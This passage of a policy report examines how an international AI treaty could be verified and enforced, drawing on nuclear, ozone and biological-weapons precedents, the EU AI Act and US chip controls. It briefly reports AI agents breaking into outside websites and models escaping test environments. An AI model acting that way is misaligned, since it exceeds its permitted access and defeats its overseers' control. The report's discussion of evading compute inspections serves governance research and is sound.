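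A secret project also needs people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not counting the people who built and supplied the data centres. Any of them might report a violation or reveal one by accident. A government could reduce this risk by using a small, carefully vetted team, and AI systems that do more of the engineering would make such a team more practical.

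### Restrictions on research

A treaty that limits research as well as compute, as the superintelligence draft would, is much harder to verify. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis which found that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Few individuals own that much computing power, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

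Inspectors also have to judge what an experiment is for. Counting chips can't settle this, because the same chips and much of the same code could serve permitted work or a banned attempt to make models more capable. Researchers keep many of their ideas in notes and conversations, which leave no hardware trace.

Some features of AI research help inspectors. Ideas that succeed in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want more compute. Scher therefore recommends reviewing training runs on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. These reviews could keep a secretly discovered method out of the largest data centres, though they could not prevent its discovery. Few people can advance the frontier, perhaps tens of thousands. Scher estimates that if governments made the research a crime, total effort might fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but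 calls the figure speculative.

Scher lists 28 possible measures. For secret projects, whistleblowers and intelligence work look most effective. One model is the American securities regulator's whistleblower programme, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also promise asylum to informants and their families. For known companies, software could review code and report only suspected violations to human inspectors. Inspectors could also work permanently inside a company, as they do at American nuclear power plants.

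A government could abuse some of these measures, using monitoring software, searches and reviews of scientific papers to suppress legitimate research or watch political opponents. Whistleblower channels carry less of this risk, which is another reason to prefer them.

A secret project currently needs both experts and chips. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, it will need only chips and a copy of a capable model, so there may be nobody to interview or recruit as an informant. Governments could monitor AI systems more closely than they could lawfully monitor people, but only on computers they knew about.

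### How a falling threshold breaks enforcement

As the compute needed for a given capability falls, training a dangerous model may eventually become as hard to detect as a small experiment. Suppose a capability takes 10^24 FLOP today. The table shows what it would take three years later, again with each chip performing 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chip-days after three years | Time on 1,000 chips | Time on 16 chips |
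|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28,900 | 29 days | About 5 years |
| Threefold | 1,070 | 26 hours | 67 days |
| Fivefold | 231 | 6 hours | 14 days |
| Sixfold | 134 | 3 hours | 8 days |

The superintelligence draft would allow clusters of up to 16 H100s outside declared facilities. After three years of sixfold improvement, one such cluster could train the model in about a week using less than 5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the draft's threshold for supervision.

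Estimates of the actual rate vary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses a figure of about threefold a year, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of language models up to 2023. That study's margin of error ran from slightly under twofold to slightly over fivefold. Ball's figure of 400% a year is about fivefold. Sixfold is therefore a fast case, though AI systems that speed up AI research could move the actual rate closer to it. However, Scher notes that some important improvements work differently at small and large scale, so a small run may not get their full benefit.

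Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite searches stop working for sites with fewer than roughly 10,000 H100s, the enforcement breaking point for this control. If a dangerous model now needs that many chips for 100 days, satellites would probably find the site unless its owner had hidden it. If efficiency improved threefold each year, 1,000 chips could do the same work in the same time after about two years, or after about 15 months if it improved sixfold. The treaty could lower its threshold to keep up, but inspectors would then be looking for sites they could not tell apart from ordinary buildings.

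Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. They think controls on new chips will last longer, because those controls apply to every chip, however low the threshold is. They say much the same about monitoring declared data centres, where inspectors could cut the power as a last resort.

Compute accounting suggests they may be too optimistic about declared sites. Today, almost 5% of the 20,000-chip data centre's monthly chip-days could go unexplained without leaving room for the banned run. After three years the limit would be about 0.2% at the threefold rate and 0.02% at the sixfold rate. Baker and colleagues expect sensors outside the chips to be too imprecise to detect such small gaps. Inspectors would then need secure features inside the chips, or governments would have to shut down data centres that were also doing useful, legal work.

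Verification can therefore delay the spread of a capability but probably cannot prevent it forever. Baker and colleagues suggest using the delay to study the newest systems and prepare defences before many others can build such systems. Limits on chip production could extend the delay, but at considerable cost.

### From a finding to a penalty

Detection deters cheating only if the violator expects a response. In the payoff model, detection deters because the other side can resume racing before the cheater gains a lead. Most research on verification does not cover how to respond to a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten leave this out, as does *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and Baker and colleagues mostly list options.

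Suppose Chinese inspectors can account for only 90% of the work at the American data centre. The gap would be large enough for a banned run, but it might also come from poor records or a faulty sensor. The inspectors could ask for an explanation and then investigate more closely. If the operator refused, the treaty could count that as a violation.

The other parties would also have to decide whether the company or the US government was responsible. Baker and colleagues would require cloud providers and host governments to report violations they could reasonably be expected to notice. If the US government reported the company promptly, the government probably had no part in the scheme. It could then prosecute the company under American law, and the other parties might not need to act.

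If doubts remained, the next step would be a formal warning, perhaps with a demand for stricter checks. But all 20,000 chips together could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about a day and a half. If the warning gave the company 30 days to reply, the company could finish the model and copy it before the reply was due. The treaty would need a power to pause suspicious work during the investigation, even though some pauses would be mistakes.

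Suppliers could then stop selling chips to the violator. This would hurt a country that imports its chips, but it would not switch off those already installed. A licence built into each chip could work faster, because the chip would slow down or stop unless an authority regularly renewed its permission. Whoever controlled the renewals could also cripple another country's AI industry for political reasons, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. The chips would also need much better protection against tampering.

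Broader sanctions could restrict trade and finance, end a security guarantee or withdraw a share of AI's benefits. Cyberattacks and military strikes are the most extreme options. All of these would also harm the countries that imposed them, so they would work best as threats that nobody had to carry out. A country might not take the threats seriously if it doubted that the others would accept that harm.

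### Major powers and countries outside the treaty

The International Atomic Energy Agency reports serious violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. An AI agency could do the same, but the United States and China could veto measures against themselves, as could the Council's other permanent members, Russia, Britain and France.

If China broke the treaty, the United States would be the country best able to respond. It could restrict chips and trade, or abandon its own limits. Abandoning them would punish China but give up the restraint the treaty was meant to secure. Baker and colleagues argue that smaller countries might trust the United States and China to watch each other, because each has its own reasons to do so. This seems plausible while both want the treaty to survive. But if both wanted to break the rules, neither would have much reason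 to accuse the other.

An American violation would be especially hard to punish by restricting chip supply. American companies design most of the advanced chips, so the pressure would have to come from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which respectively make the chips, the memory and the chipmaking machines. All three rely on the United States for their security. China could retaliate with trade restrictions, but it could not easily cut American companies off from computing power.

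Force would be a poor remedy against the United States or China. An attack on a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, and an attack based on a mistaken finding of a violation would be worse. Each country would comply mainly so that the other keeps restraining itself.

A country that never joined the treaty cannot violate it, but members could refuse to sell it chips and stop its developers from renting computers in their territory. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found only one that would restrict outsiders' access to cloud computing. Without that restriction, a country that members refuse to sell chips to could still rent access to them.

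The UN Charter makes force against an outsider difficult to justify, because it generally permits force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. A government might claim that a foreign training run threatened its survival, but it would struggle to show that the run was an armed attack. Economic pressure is therefore more realistic than force.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

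Governments might need fewer penalties if the AI systems they used could not easily break the rules. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes such a limit for AI agents, which can pursue a goal without step-by-step instructions. A treaty-following agent would obey the state that deployed it unless an order would violate a designated treaty.

Suppose the United States and China agree not to use AI agents against each other's power grids. An American official tells an agent to gather public information about a Chinese power company and then disable its network. The agent would compare the order with the treaty, gather the information and refuse to disable the network.

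The proposal could make some agreements easier to accept. If China could confirm that American officials' AI agents had the restriction, it would not have to monitor every order those officials gave. Each government would also have more reason to believe that the other would keep its later promises, including promises to share AI's benefits. Because the agents would interpret the treaty in good faith, they would be less likely to exploit a loophole on a government's behalf.

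For this to work, agents would have to understand legal language, apply it to situations its drafters did not foresee, and keep refusing when their own operators pressed them. *Treaty-Following AI* cites the legal reasoning of frontier models and developers' existing practice of training models to follow written principles as promising signs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a similar restriction as probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but potentially extremely difficult for much more capable ones. OpenAI's agents have already broken into outside websites, so developers cannot yet assume that agents will stay within their limits.

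The other side would also need proof that the restricted model was the one in use. A government could show inspectors a treaty-following agent and run an unrestricted one elsewhere. Governments would therefore still have to check declared data centres and search for hidden ones, although the proposal would reduce the need to monitor individual orders.

The legal conditions are less demanding. States would have to agree on an authoritative text and on who answers for an agent's mistakes. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes extending existing rules on state responsibility so that an agent's actions count as those of the state that deployed it. The agent would not need legal personhood. The scheme could operate before states settled the question of responsibility, though less effectively.

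American and Chinese agents might also read the same clause differently. They could use the general rules for interpreting treaties, which are based on the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and the treaty's purpose. Or the treaty could set its own rules of interpretation and create a body to settle disputes, whose decisions the agents would have to follow.

The proposal focuses on agents that states deploy and leaves those of private companies for later work. It suits rules about how governments use AI, such as limits on cyberattacks, better than a cap on training. It could still help enforce a ban on research if AI systems did most of that research. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could remove that behaviour, but it would need people to do so, and one of them might become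 a whistleblower.

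## Lessons drawn from treaties on other dangers

Supporters of an AI treaty often point out that governments hostile to each other have made binding agreements on dangerous technology before. Sceptics cite treaties that governments broke or never finished. The table lists the main examples, with times counted from the first serious proposal or the start of talks.

| Agreement | Began | In force | Main reason to agree | Who checks |
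|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 1953 | 1957 | Access to civilian nuclear technology | IAEA inspectors, since 1962 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1958 | 1970 | Fear that many more states would build the bomb | IAEA inspectors |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1981 | 1988 | Both sides had missiles to trade | American and Soviet inspectors |
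| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 1985 | 1989 | Affordable substitutes | Governments report their own figures |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1975 | Doubts about the weapons' military value | Nobody routinely |
| Pandemic Agreement | 2021 | Not yet | Covid-19 | Governments would report to a conference of the parties |

### Nuclear inspection

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA opened in 1957. He wanted it to take over so much American and Soviet uranium and plutonium that neither country could destroy the other in a surprise attack. David Fischer, one of the IAEA's first officials, recalls in *Looking back* that this plan was already dead when the agency opened. He describes a board that met six or seven times in 1958, for a week at a time, and argued about matters such as which delegation should represent China.

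At first the agency had no safeguards, which are checks on whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons. It made its first inspection in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway. American and Soviet views on safeguards began to converge in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. The agency launched two comprehensive safeguards systems between 1964 and 1971.

According to the IAEA, nuclear safeguards depend largely on accounting for material. Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships out 100 kg. It should have 150 kg left. If inspectors measure only 140 kg, the missing 10 kg exceeds the 8 kg that the agency treats as roughly enough for one bomb. Seals and cameras help show whether anyone moved material between visits.

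Compute accounting would apply the same idea to data centres, with two disadvantages. The compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends mainly on physics and has changed little in decades. Someone who steals a model also leaves the original in place, so a stocktake would not reveal the theft.

The NPT gave the inspectors much more to check, but it imposed unequal duties. Five states that had already tested nuclear weapons (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep them if they promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members renounced nuclear weapons and accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours would not build nuclear weapons either. The Arms Control Association notes that the treaty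 does not require the five to accept safeguards, though all of them have volunteered some civilian sites.

An AI treaty with the same division of duties would send inspectors to Brazil and India but leave most American and Chinese data centres alone. It might slow the spread of frontier AI to new countries, but it would do little to restrain the United States and China, which build most of it.

### How nuclear safeguards have failed

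In Iraq, inspectors checked the material the government had declared and missed a secret weapons programme, which was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, an optional extra agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared activity, usually at 24 hours' notice. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 136 of the 181 states with comprehensive safeguards in 2023 also had the protocol in force.

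North Korea's case was different because inspectors detected a problem. In 1992 they found that their samples did not match the country's account of its plutonium. North Korea refused them further access, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iran remains a member, but according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026), it has not let inspectors into the sites that the United States bombed in June 2025. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

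Nine states now have nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s, so the spread has been much slower than he feared. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves some of the credit, along with American security guarantees and the cost of building a bomb.

The NPT's 191 parties also hold regular conferences to review it, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames each deadlock on a single regional issue, most recently Iran. The inspections continue because they rest on agreements already in force. If an AI treaty's members were likely to quarrel, its inspections would also need to be able to continue when a review conference fails.

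### American and Soviet missile cuts

The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 of them by 1991 under each other's inspection, and each stationed monitors outside one of the other's missile factories. START then cut their long-range weapons. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. It had 12,241 in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

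These treaties are the best evidence that rivals can let each other inspect their most sensitive technology. But the countries cut their arsenals after four decades of racing, when each had far more warheads than it needed to deter the other and could give up thousands without fearing defeat. There is no level of AI that the United States and China both consider enough. A moratorium on superintelligence would also require them to give up something neither had yet built.

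The missile treaties have not lasted either. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

### Substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals

Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. Governments adopted a framework convention in 1985 and added the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The protocol originally required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

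This was affordable because chemical companies could make substitutes that kept food cold and spray cans working without CFCs. American officials also estimated that the benefits of cutting CFCs, mainly fewer skin cancers, would far exceed the cost even if the United States acted alone. In the earlier payoff table, this means restraint was America's best choice whatever other countries did.

Frontier AI has only a partial substitute. A ban on general superintelligence could still allow specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. These could deliver many of the medical and scientific benefits. But they would not give a government the broad military and economic lead it might hope to get from superintelligence, so it would still have a reason to race.

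The protocol also used trade to persuade countries to join. From 1990, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, so a producing country that refused to join lost most of its customers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help cover the cost. Restricting AI chips could put similar pressure on most countries, though not on the United States.

Governments report their own production and trade in CFCs, but scientists can check those reports independently by measuring the gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government acted. Scientists could not detect a secret AI training run this way, because it leaves no such trace in the atmosphere.

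The feature of the Montreal Protocol most worth copying is its adjustable schedule. A two-thirds majority can tighten the timetable for a chemical already on the list and bind every member, including those that voted against the change. In practice, members have acted by consensus. They agreed in 1990 to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

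An AI treaty could use the same rule to lower a compute threshold without waiting for dozens of parliaments to ratify the change. The United States and China would then have to accept that other countries might outvote them. If they insisted on a veto, the threshold could stay where it was while training became cheaper.

### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1968, and the United States renounced its own programme a year later. American officials doubted that germs were much use in war, particularly to a country with nuclear weapons. The resulting convention prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the convention now binds 189 countries but has no independent inspection body.

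The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist from the programme defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the violation in 1992. Other members could have complained to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

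Governments negotiated an inspection system from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspections would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of American companies and of its biodefence research. Members are still discussing inspections. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), a working group that covers compliance and verification had five negotiating days left after August to finish its recommendations for a review conference in 2027.

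Biology is hard to inspect because a small laboratory can make a weapon with the same equipment it uses for vaccines. Frontier AI is currently easier to inspect, since the largest training runs need conspicuous data centres. As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, inspecting AI will become less like inspecting nuclear plants and more like inspecting biology laboratories.

### The unfinished pandemic agreement

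Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement by consensus on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of negotiations. The United States stayed out of the final talks, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. To reach a text the other countries could accept, negotiators dropped or postponed much of what they disagreed on. An early draft supported temporary waivers of patent rights, but the final text leaves technology transfer to mutually agreed terms.

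The hardest dispute is over the postponed annex on sharing pathogens. Richer countries want companies to have rapid access to data on new pathogens. Poorer countries had to wait for Covid-19 vaccines, so they want guaranteed supplies in return for sharing. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo'* (2026) describes this dispute well, but its headline is wrong, because no country can sign until the annex is ready.

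Negotiators missed their first deadline for the annex, in May 2026. They reported "significant progress" on 13 November and planned three more rounds in early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Even if they finish by their new deadline of May 2027, the agreement will still need 60 ratifications.

The dispute is mostly between rich and poor countries, so it is weak evidence about whether the United States and China could agree on AI. It is more relevant to the other countries a broad AI treaty would need. If Kenya or Indonesia gave up the right to train frontier models, it would want a guaranteed share of the benefits and would probably not accept a promise to settle the details later.

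### How long treaties take

The five agreements in the table that took effect did so about four to twelve years after work on them began. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which has inspectors, took about seventeen years. At the INF Treaty's pace, a new agreement would need about six years of talks before signing, and a compute threshold proposed at the start would probably be useless by the time the talks ended.

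Governments can move much faster after a disaster. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September the IAEA's members had adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and one on helping them respond. The notification convention took effect in October. But neither convention closed a reactor or limited how reactors could be built. After a serious AI accident, governments might agree within months on a duty to report incidents but take years to agree on limits on training.

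### The House of Lords debate

British peers debated several of these precedents on 29 January 2026 (Hansard, 2026). Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer whom ControlAI was supporting, asked whether the government planned to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. He told those who thought the times too hostile for this that countries had reached agreements in times as bad or worse. He cited a nuclear treaty of the 1980s, presumably the INF Treaty, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every country has joined.

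Hunt also praised the British committee under Mary Warnock that recommended a 14-day limit on embryo research at a time when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. The limit is closer to his proposal than the missile treaties are, because it came before the technology. But Parliament could impose it without a treaty, and no country expected to gain military power from longer experiments on embryos.

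Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, went further and said, wrongly, that every country had signed the Montreal Protocol within two years. It had 46 signatories when the signing period closed in 1988 and did not reach universal membership until 2009. His broader point still holds, because the main producers did agree quickly.

Several peers who took the danger seriously doubted that a moratorium would work. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought it highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI while President Trump was in office. Lord Tarassenko considered a moratorium unenforceable and preferred an ethics commission and a consultation on compulsory safety testing. Lord Patel also expected moratoriums to fail and favoured "measured regulation" in cooperation with other countries.

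Lord Markham, another Conservative, drew the opposite lesson from nuclear weapons. He argued that North Korea built them even though they need huge facilities that other countries can see. He thought superintelligence would need fewer resources and be easier to hide, so a "one-sided moratorium" would leave the West behind North Korea or even al-Qaeda. Hunt had asked for an international moratorium, but undetected cheating would make it one-sided. Markham's claim about hiding is weaker for now, because a terrorist group would struggle to obtain and power tens of thousands of advanced chips.

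Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, said that Britain regulates most AI systems at the point of use, through existing regulators, and that its AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models. She also described Britain's work with other countries on testing methods, and argued that Britain's security depended on being competitive in AI. She never mentioned a moratorium, so she did not answer the argument from precedent.

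### Inspecting AI where companies build it

In July 2026, Gabriel Accascina, a former UN Development Programme official, cited the nuclear precedent to support a smaller step. He argued that the UN deals only with AI's effects on the countries that receive it and has no meaningful presence where companies build and release frontier models. The IAEA, by contrast, works inside the facilities that handle nuclear material. Britain and the United States already test frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers, and he asked why the other 191 UN members should not have the same assurance.

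Accascina accepts that neither the United States nor China seems eager to open its laboratories, but argues that agreement between Washington and Moscow looked just as unlikely in 1953. The IAEA was operating four years later because, in his account, both governments had concluded it was better to see what the other was doing.

Fischer's account undermines this version of events. The IAEA existed in 1957, but it inspected nothing for another five years and did not have a comprehensive safeguards system until the mid-1960s. As inspections spread, they fell mainly on countries without nuclear weapons. American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's missile sites in 1988, under a separate treaty between the two countries. The IAEA is therefore a poor precedent for quickly putting UN staff inside the leading powers' most sensitive facilities.

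The early IAEA is a better precedent for Accascina's proposal, a small UN unit that would evaluate models if developers invited it. The agency survived its early years by helping poorer countries with nuclear technology and promoting medical and scientific uses of radiation. It therefore had staff and laboratories when the United States and the Soviet Union became willing to support safeguards. A UN evaluation unit could build up similar expertise without a treaty, but developers could refuse to be evaluated until governments gave it legal powers.

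### What a precedent can prove

Rival powers can agree to admit each other's inspectors, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty. But this does not show that the United States and China will do the same for AI, because several of the conditions that made the treaty possible do not hold for AI. These include large existing stockpiles on both sides and weapons that are easy to count.

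Past treaty failures are also weak evidence that an AI treaty would fail. Soviet cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention shows that a ban without inspections can fail, which most supporters of a verified AI treaty already believe. It would count against their proposal only if AI proved as hard to inspect as biology. North Korea's nuclear programme is a more serious problem for them, because inspectors found a discrepancy in what the country had declared and other governments still could not stop the programme.

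Famous cases are also a poor guide to how often treaties work. Suppose governments consider treaties on 100 dangers. On 60 they never begin serious talks, on 30 they agree on something weak, and on ten they solve most of the problem. If people remember eight of the successes and the eight worst failures, treaties seem to work half the time, when the real rate is one in ten. A supporter who lists only the successes and a sceptic who lists only the failures will also get the rate wrong. Even a complete list of signed treaties would overstate the success rate, because it would leave out the 60 dangers on which serious talks never began.

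Comparing similar cases is more useful than counting them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 both set binding limits on atmospheric pollution. But cutting greenhouse gases cost far more than replacing CFCs, and American senators objected that China would have no target under Kyoto. The United States never ratified it. Kyoto's successor, the Paris Agreement, attracted more than 190 parties by letting each country choose its own target. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* explains that countries have no legal duty to meet those targets, so they can promise little or miss them without a formal penalty.

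Frontier AI is currently closer to the Kyoto case. Restraint looks disadvantageous to the leading countries, and each fears that the other would benefit from it. That could change if a government came to believe that its own developers would probably lose control of a more powerful system. If each additional country in the race added enough to the danger, a country would gain from restraint even while others raced, just as the United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if others did not.

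## National laws that reach across borders

A government that controls something a foreign AI developer needs can impose rules on that developer without a treaty or the consent of the developer's home government. The EU sets conditions for selling in its market of about 450 million people, and the United States does so for buying advanced chips, nearly all of which depend on American technology.

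### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act covers companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. The Act adds duties for models that pose a "systemic risk", and presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. If an American company placed a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP on the EU market, the presumption would apply, because that is twenty times the threshold. A provider can contest the presumption, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add models below the threshold.

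Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used in training, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) sets out the extra duties for models with systemic risk. Their providers must:

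- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the hardware that holds it against cyberattack.

A provider that publishes a model's weights under an open licence can be exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

These duties began in August 2025, with a transition period for models already on sale. A provider can show that it complies by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Soares reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, while X signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, but it still has to obey the Act.

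Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and restrict the model's sale, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, even if it earned little of that turnover in Europe. For practices that the Act bans outright, the maximum is €35 million or 7% of turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the newest such ban, on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

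### Enforcement so far

The Commission's AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. In some requests, the Office asked leading developers how they secured their models, used outside evaluators and monitored models after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab48, so the Act already reaches some developers in a country that has accepted no international limits on frontier AI.

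On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

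By late November the Commission had not publicly fined a developer under these rules or ordered a model off the market. Four months is too short to judge a regulator, but the Commission's capacity is a concern. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), although a panel of 60 outside experts supports it. An open letter summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) warns that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about compute and test results.

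### The Brussels effect

EU rules can change how companies behave outside the EU. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. CeSIA's *International Governance* distinguishes a de facto version, in which companies apply EU standards everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making two, from a de jure version, in which other governments pass similar laws.

The de facto version depends on costs. Suppose a company would spend €100 million a year to apply EU rules to everything it sells, or €150 million to maintain a separate European product. It would apply the rules everywhere. If the separate product cost only €60 million, it would apply them only in Europe. And if the company earned only €50 million a year in Europe before these costs, it would do better to leave the European market.

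Whether a company applies a European rule worldwide may depend on the duty. Developers usually sell the same trained model in many countries, so testing it for dangerous capabilities and protecting it from theft help people outside Europe as much as Europeans. A notice telling users that they are talking to a machine is much easier to limit to Europe. The duties most relevant to catastrophic risk are therefore among the most likely to spread beyond Europe, provided the company keeps selling there.

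Companies have sometimes withheld products from a market because of its regulations. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its coming multimodal Llama models in the EU because it found European regulation too unpredictable. Europeans went without the models, while Meta continued to develop them and release them elsewhere. A developer is more likely to withhold a free model than one that earns billions of euros from European customers.

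The American government may also retaliate on behalf of its companies. Soares reports that after the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". A fine for breaching the AI Act would probably provoke a similar response, and the Commission might then have to weigh the safety of a model against the risk of tariffs on European cars.

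Europe's dependence on American models makes its strongest sanction, ordering a model off the market, harder to use. If the Commission did this to a leading model, European companies would lose a tool that their foreign competitors kept. They faced a similar loss in June 2026, when the United States barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models unless the Commerce Department licensed their access, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يبحث عن طريقة لتجاوز حظر ترامب على نماذج «أنثروبيك»*. European leaders spent the following week asking for the models back. G7 governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

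The de jure version is harder to measure, because two governments may adopt similar rules without one copying the other. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also sets extra requirements for the largest models, but its legislators had their own reasons to act. CeSIA thinks governments may borrow the EU's working definitions of terms such as "systemic risk", which would at least make their laws easier to combine.

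### Macron's condition for market access

In November 2026, Macron proposed making market access depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call. This would change little in the EU, where the AI Act already requires much of what those principles contain, including incident reports. Virkkunen told ECO that providers of very capable models must also have outside experts test them. The proposal would change the most in countries without such a law.

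These countries would have more leverage if they all accepted the same outside evaluation. Suppose an evaluation costs a developer €30 million a year, and each of 18 countries is worth €5 million a year to it. If only one country demanded an evaluation, the developer would leave that country. If all 18 accepted the same one, the developer would spend €30 million to keep €90 million of business. But if each country insisted on its own, the developer would have to spend €30 million for every €5 million it kept, and would leave them all.

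If signing were the only requirement, a company could agree to the principles, enter the market and then refuse to let anyone test its models. The law setting the condition would therefore have to define an adequate evaluation and let officials suspend sales. Google and Meta were not among the Paris Call's first signatories, so applying the condition to them could provoke the same American retaliation that the EU faces.

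### American control over chips

Export controls usually apply to goods that leave a country. American controls on AI chips also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan using American software and equipment, so a sale from Taiwan to Thailand may need a licence from Washington. The chip remains subject to American controls even after someone installs it in a foreign-made server, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. A foreign company that ignores the rules risks losing future supply.

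The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. A year later it extended its licence requirements to more than 40 other countries to stop Chinese buyers from obtaining chips through them, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Japan and the Netherlands have cooperated by restricting exports of chipmaking equipment. Under BIS guidance issued in May 2026, the licence requirement also covers companies outside China whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026).

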